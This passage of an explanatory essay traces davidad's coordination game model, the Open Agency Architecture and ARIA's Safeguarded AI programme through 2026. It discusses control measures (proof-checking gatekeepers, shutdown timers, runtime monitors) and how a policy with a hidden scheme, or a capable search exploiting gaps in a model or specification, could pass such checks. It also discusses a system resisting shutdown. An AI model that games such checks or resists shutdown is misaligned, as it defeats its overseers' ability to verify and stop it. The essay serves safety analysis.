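So the targets are slightly too generous. With 5% of the value kept, the work can take at most about 14 years. An accessible version of the thesis, which describes the chart in words, puts the stag hunt at 50% competitiveness and above. That can't be right for α₀, since it would exclude davidad's own points at 6% and 20% (the chart's rounder figure for the hopeful case). The percentages fit the boundaries for α, so they are probably values of α rather than α₀.

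Two of the three points on davidad's chart represent perceptions. He expected a working demonstration to change what decision-makers believed about how long the strategy would take and how much it would cost. Funding that research was therefore a way to make them "well-informed," as the 2022 test requires. davidad recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that in 2022 he had estimated the Open Agency Architecture would take 5 to 10 years, while Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, had said 30 to 60. If safe systems keep 5% of the value, decision-makers face a stag hunt under davidad's estimate and a deadlock under Leahy's.

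Even where the model allows cooperation, it can be fragile. At "perception after success", each player has to be about 87% sure that the other will cooperate. The result also depends heavily on the promise to share. If a player who lost to a safe design got 10% instead of 99%, even the hopeful case would be a prisoner's dilemma.

The 50% accident risk matters just as much. davidad chose it as the "minimally confident" value, because no true probability can be more than 50 points away from it, and not as a forecast. In the hopeful case, the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma once both players put the risk below about 34%. At 5%, a player who races against a safe opponent expects 0.94 instead of 0.66. Anything that convinces developers that ordinary AI is fairly safe, whether or not it is, therefore makes this kind of agreement harder to keep.

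The thesis includes some help against cheating. Its authoring and proof-checking tools were to be open source, partly so that countries and companies could verify certificates showing that one another's AI systems complied with agreed norms. But certificates cover only declared systems. As davidad pointed out in 2026, a data centre can be hidden under a mountain, and unlike a nuclear test, it leaves no trace in the air or the ground.

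### The agreement has not come

Nora Ammann, who took over the programme from davidad, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* states that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The gatekeeper is the safeguard that would let an AI act only with a checked proof. The programme turned instead to making society more resilient.

davidad was blunter in July. He told The Cognitive Revolution that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 had assumed international coordination, in which every player with enough computing power to be dangerous would use his method or an equivalent one. He no longer thought this politically feasible. One reason was a Chinese project, which Reuters had reported at the end of 2025, to break the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Whether the project succeeds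 hardly matters for his argument. Chinese leaders have reason enough to believe that it will, and davidad thinks this alone makes a general slowdown unviable. He didn't spell out the step in between, but presumably a country that expects to make its own chips has less reason to accept limits and less to fear from a chip embargo if it breaks them.

His other reason follows the game model closely. If everyone believed that the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, he said, coordination would be very easy. But the perceived risk had been falling since about 2024, and slowing down had become a dominated strategy for many players, meaning that they do better by racing whatever the others do. Each side now fears its own AI less than it fears a rival who secretly breaks the deal. Some players would be happier racing even "if everyone were magically to slow down", which is a deadlock that no inspection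 regime can fix.

davidad did not give up on cooperation between the United States and China, which he considers far more feasible than most Americans do. He proposes a narrower deal against misuse. Both countries would stop publishing the weights of their most advanced models, the files that let anyone run a copy, and would offer the models only through services that filter dangerous requests. Each could keep racing for military and economic advantage, so neither has to trust the other very far. Such a deal could well pass the 2022 test, but it leaves the acute risk period open, since the countries' own projects go on.

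He also thought that a big warning shot, clearly different from misuse, might still change people's minds, though he considered this unlikely. Events in the following months were discouraging. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a pact between the White House and the industry as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". In Basu's summary, the pact's terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

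### The accords of autumn 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed this pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Under the one-page accord, each company is to have four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and it mentions future laws only vaguely.

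These six companies might have enough weight to come close to an implementation-adequate coalition in the United States, though no Chinese developer was among them. But they agreed to supervise the default rather than replace it. None of them promised to hold back a system until it had a quantitative guarantee, or to accept lower earnings to reduce risk. Better audits may still make an accident less likely, which would be worthwhile even if everyone keeps racing.

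Lack of information doesn't seem to be the whole problem. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". A company that knows the danger and would like everyone to slow down, but keeps racing, is behaving like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. But it might simply think the risk is worth taking.

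Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Élysée, the French president's office, issued on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to the text Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This is close to the reasoning behind a pivotal process, but the signatories present the declaration as a foundation for the safe adoption of AI and do not commit to restricting themselves to provably safe systems.

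*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French Centre for AI Safety complained that the call is too weak. The shutdown promise is the closest either accord comes to the guarantees davidad wanted, but a company can install a shutdown mechanism without knowing whether it would work on a system that resisted.

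Countries have reached wider agreement only on weaker terms. In February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah reported in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

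## How the post shaped the Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI

davidad expected negotiations to go well once a good strategy had become clear, and within a week he had published a candidate. *AI Neorealism* itself drew a single comment, from a reader who joked that "the safety-first approach" would have been a better phrase than "ethically end the acute risk period". The real debate took place under the Open Agency Architecture. davidad opened that plan with the post's core question and called it "a first pass" at communicating his answer.

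The Open Agency Architecture takes its name from the work of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. His *The Open Agency Model* argues for "open agencies", in which people guide many AI systems with separate jobs, instead of one opaque agent. The fullest account of davidad's version is Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, published in April 2023 and proofread by davidad. It compares davidad's version to an international organisation.

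### From a model of the world to a policy

davidad separates three jobs that a single large network might otherwise do together: learning how the world works, planning, and acting. He points to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, as evidence that the best performance doesn't always come from one undivided network.

The work begins with AI "modellers", which turn data and scientific knowledge into a formal world-model. People review the model piece by piece, as programmers review one another's code. Some modellers search for histories that the model allows but that would astonish a human expert. Other AI systems, the "elicitors", help stakeholders express what they want in the model's formal language. Some elicitors search for histories that satisfy every stated wish but that people would still hate.

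A learning system then searches for policies that do well in the model, while a verified simulator searches for ways each policy could go wrong. A bargaining solver calculates how much each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects one for which no alternative would make some stakeholders better off without making others worse off. The stakeholders then compare this policy with where the world is heading anyway and vote on whether to deploy it, perhaps by weighted majority, which applies the post's success criterion on a smaller scale.

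The approved policy works at a high level and delegates small tasks to short-lived systems. Kolly and Segerie suggest a time limit of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the systems under it.

### Four hypotheses

Scientific sufficiency is the hypothesis that developers can train a world-model that is accurate enough for ending the acute risk period and that a group of people can fully understand, as they understand existing science. The post's threat model doesn't rely on what a network seems to have learned internally, so the plan moves the learned knowledge into a form that people can read and discards whatever doesn't fit. davidad thought this was likely to work for world-models but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but no one can understand the best way to play.

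The world-model represents uncertainty with credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions used when nobody knows which single distribution is right. For example, if the chance of a flood is between 1% and 3%, a guarantee has to hold at 3%.

Deontic sufficiency is the hypothesis that avoiding a list of specified harms is enough for existential safety. Each harm is represented by a feature of a possible history, which has the value 0 if the harm is absent and a negative value if it occurs. With this hypothesis, davidad makes concrete the post's claim that human values in full are not on the critical path. Kolly and Segerie give his analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Davidad hoped to define most harms as violations of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and everything else. Such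 a rule could cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

In symbols, let M(π) be the set of probability distributions over histories h that the world-model allows when policy π acts, and let d₁, …, dₙ be the harm features. A proof of safety has to establish

P(dⱼ(h) ≥ −δ for every j) ≥ 1 − ε, for every P in M(π),

where δ is the amount of harm that the stakeholders tolerate and ε is the tolerated chance of exceeding it.

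Model-checking feasibility is the hypothesis that an algorithm could prove such bounds for trained policies. Powerful AI would suggest where to search for a proof, which affects how long the check takes but not whether its answer is correct. In the plan, model checking addresses the tie-breaking assumption because whether a policy's proof succeeds doesn't depend on how training selected that policy.

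davidad adds a condition about timing. All this has to become possible soon enough that switching "would be a strong Pareto improvement for an implementation-adequate coalition", which is the post's test word for word. A flawless checker that arrived after the decision-makers had lost interest would therefore falsify the hypothesis.

Time-bounded optimisation is the thesis that developers can put a time limit on an AI's task so that even a very capable system avoids lock-in, the permanent fixing of somebody's values or power. It builds on the post's example of a safety guarantee, shutdown by a deadline. One method is a reward that turns negative if the system is still running after the deadline, which davidad describes as a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. He was "pretty confident" of the thesis, but it is hard to reconcile with deontic sufficiency. He wrote that the founding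 coalition might let the top-level policy run for decades, while Kolly and Segerie report that he was optimistic about finding a list of harms to avoid that would keep people safe for a few weeks. A list good enough for weeks could easily miss a harm that builds up over years, such as the economic squeeze.

davidad expected that if any hypothesis failed, people would notice before deployment, so that the plan would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is convincing for model-checking, because without a proof nothing runs. It is less convincing for scientific and deontic sufficiency. A proof can succeed against a model that leaves out a dangerous mechanism, or a specification that leaves out a harm, and then only human reviewers and the search for strange histories stand in the way.

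### The debate under the plan

davidad had announced that he would seed the comments with questions and answers of his own, so some of the objections there are ones he anticipated. To the question about inner misalignment, he replied that model-checking could rule out bad behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, relative to the specification, whether or not hidden goals were the cause.

The question about formal specifications is harder. Nobody has a formal specification of what they want in their head, and people are bad at judging formal statements of even a few hundred lines. They would need some informal process to decide whether to trust the specification, so why not rely on that process directly? davidad answered that informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He argued that laws, which draw increasingly formal lines around what is definitely bad,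 have done much to reduce bad things. He also pointed out that Google has billions of lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people. But unlike a bug that Google's reviewers miss, which can be fixed later, a mistake in this specification might be irreversible.

One reader found the plan "far too ambitious" and proposed starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours. These worlds could be used to test new forms of government such as futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets determine policies. davidad agreed about starting small.

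Another reader restated part of the plan as a theorem that a given policy will, with fairly high probability in every model in the credal set, put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and have no other large effect. The hope is that any policy with a hidden scheme fails in at least one of these models, while some useful policy passes in all of them. The reader argued that if this works, there should be a toy example that shows it, and davidad reportedly agreed. The approach could also fail because no useful policy passes. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad calls an AI that does nothing the most likely failure. He adds that some valuable tasks would still be possible, such as having robots install solar panels without hurting animals, even if they didn't end the acute risk period.

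davidad also admitted that he would rather trust AI systems as "virtuous moral agents" than as safety-critical machinery. He feared that nobody would work out how to do so before AGI arrived. By 2026, he had come to think that training leads there more readily than he had expected.

### Does the plan avoid the central problem?

davidad quoted an argument that Nate Soares of MIRI had made against Drexler and answered it as an objection he expected. Soares argued that if an AI is split into separate services, either the services are too weak to matter or one of them contains enough AGI to bring back the whole alignment problem.

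davidad accepted that his plan contains such a service. It is the planner, he wrote, and formal specifications and model-checking point it at the right objective. He also accepted that the plan goes around the central problem, if that means building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. Something more ambitious would be needed in the long run. He offered the plan as a compromise because time was short and theory had not advanced far enough.

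Another reader replied that the central problem is the more modest one of building a system that gains enough new understanding for some impressive task without killing you. This reader guessed that the problem was hidden in the modelling step and warned of a shell game. *Shell games* uses this metaphor for alignment schemes in which every part is supposedly too weak to push the world around, yet the whole is supposedly powerful, and it is never clear where the power comes from. davidad replied that the modellers would mostly consolidate known science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which is the planner's job.

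This answers the objection that the plan hides the dangerous part. It also means that a very capable search process will be looking for policies that pass the check, and a policy can pass by exploiting any gap in the model or specification. The plan moves the alignment problem out of the network and into documents that people can inspect, which is real progress if they can do so well enough.

Soares remained doubtful that the technical hopes would work out, but Kolly and Segerie quote him as crediting davidad with "a plan that is maybe feasible if they do work out", which he considered rare.

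### Later uses and the missing prototype

Kolly and Segerie called the plan crazy and the problem "crazy hard". The world-model alone would be among the largest scientific projects in history, although davidad thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Their main worry was timing. They expected the plan to need AI more capable than a system that could publish at leading machine-learning conferences, and they thought AI at that level could already start improving itself. The large labs would have to stop building bigger models for at least a year, just when building them became most tempting. Progress in verification was more encouraging, as the best methods could handle networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022.

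One reviewer of the explanation found the comparison with the collider very implausible and doubted that anyone could use the method to run a provably safe robot factory, which the reviewer considered a minimal requirement for useful AI. The reviewer wanted small prototypes early, because they would probably fail. One of the two people who wrote the explanation later made a similar complaint, that nobody had produced the toy version in a Super Mario game two years after the 2023 roadmap included it. They argued that it should already have existed if it was easy, and that people needed to know if it was hard. A reader who had spent half a year studying the underlying mathematics could not tell what such a game was supposed to be.

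Other writers took up the post's ordering of problems. A LessWrong post from January 2024 links to it and argues from deontic sufficiency that safety should come before full alignment. Roman Leventov and Rafael Kaufmann quote the core question in *Gaia Network* (2023) as an aim they share with davidad, but they propose a different route, in which many small models, each connected to a real farm or business, would trade knowledge and be constantly corrected by events. They object that davidad separates modelling from action too much and doesn't explain who would train and deploy the lower-level systems, or whether he intends "a planned economy all the way down". Their network could start at once, and its builders had already tried a prototype on land use, but it lacks the formal guarantees that the threat model calls for.

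### The gatekeeper and three doubts

In March 2024, davidad noted on the plan that it was largely outdated. His thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had replaced it, though he still considered the programme an open agency architecture. It had separate applications, each with its own gatekeeper, instead of the coalition's single world-spanning policy.

davidad's 2024 thesis describes three tasks for the AI inside a gatekeeper. It helps experts build a mathematical model of the setting, say a power grid, and specify what counts as safe. It searches for a proof that the chance of harm stays below a set limit, which a simple and separately verified program then checks. And it trains a version of a powerful model into a network for which such proofs are feasible. If the safety check fails while the system is running, a more cautious backup takes over.

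davidad contrasted this with ordinary safety testing, in which evaluators try a finite set of questions. A clean result gives little confidence about prompts outside the set, and users can also combine a model with other software in ways that nobody tested. He wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite family of starting conditions. This is the post's concern with untested inputs in engineering terms.

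Each technical area of the programme addressed a reason for thinking that all this was hopeless.

| Area in 2024 | The doubt | Planned demonstration | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians model their own systems | Expanded and renamed Tooling |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | A controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Cancelled |
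| Applications | Everyone will use mainstream AI anyway | An organisation that relies on such a system in production | Redirected to cybersecurity |

### The change of course in November 2025

The machine-learning area was meant to be one large effort inside a single British institution, but it was stopped. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he told colleagues he would probably select none of the teams applying for the main phase. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", an option that had not occurred to davidad.

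davidad expected frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities "soon by default", so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. He argued that the tools could also help train the next models, because a proof checker passes code only if it is correct in every case, which makes it much harder to fool than a set of tests.

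This was a sensible use of the money, but it left the second doubt in the table largely unanswered. A general model that is good at writing proofs makes a certified controller easier to build, though it doesn't show that the controller would outperform an uncertified one.

ARIA next dropped its planned call for physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to its programme page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general chat interface. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which progress had proved wrong. This affects the whole idea of a gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper can only stop systems that have to pass through it. If dangerous models are available elsewhere, defenders need software that withstands them.

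Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded davidad as director, and he became its technical adviser. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Much of the 2022 reasoning survives in Ammann's 2026 thesis. AI agents search for proofs and a small trusted program checks them, so nobody needs to trust the agents blindly. People audit the models and specifications. The mathematics still combines ordinary probabilities with the uncertainty that credal sets express. A specification can still limit the harm a system causes compared with doing nothing, an idea from a footnote to the 2022 plan. Ammann also keeps the search for fair ways to bargain over acceptable risks.

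The biggest part of the post that the programme has dropped is the plan for ending the acute risk period, which it replaced with a focus on resilience. The programme has also become less wary of trained AI. She writes that how much the agents can help depends on how reliable and aligned they are, and the programme is watching whether it can assume that frontier models stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The 2022 threat model ruled out relying on such an assumption.

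### What machine-checked proofs settle

AI has become much better at formal proof since davidad wrote the plan. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025), one of the works Ammann draws on, describes an AI system that writes computer-checkable proofs at the level of the mathematical olympiads, which are contests for gifted school students. This progress makes it more plausible that AI could do the enormous amount of proving that davidad's plan needs.

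But a mathematical theorem can have a very short statement. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is just the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians can see at a glance whether a computer is checking the right claim, and the claim involves no weather, machinery or people. A proof that an AI will keep a power grid stable depends on a model of demand, equipment and failures. If the model omits the way a heatwave disables several transformers at once, the grid can fail even if the proof is correct. Ammann similarly writes that as proofs scale up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

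Proving that neural networks in physical systems behave correctly is also a different kind of problem, and a direct proof may be impractical. Ammann's thesis proposes certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Finding one shows that the system is stable. An AI can search for the certificate, and people don't have to trust the AI because they can check what it finds.

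Cybersecurity is a good place to start because a program's code already describes much of what it will do. HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. But the effort of proof grew quickly with the size of the system, and AI should help most with this problem. Moving from software to power grids or medical devices raises the question of scientific sufficiency again, and mathematical proof can't settle it.

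The programme's partial remedy is a backup controller and a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model while the system runs. The monitor can catch mistakes that reviewers missed if the mismatch appears in the measurements while there is still time to act.
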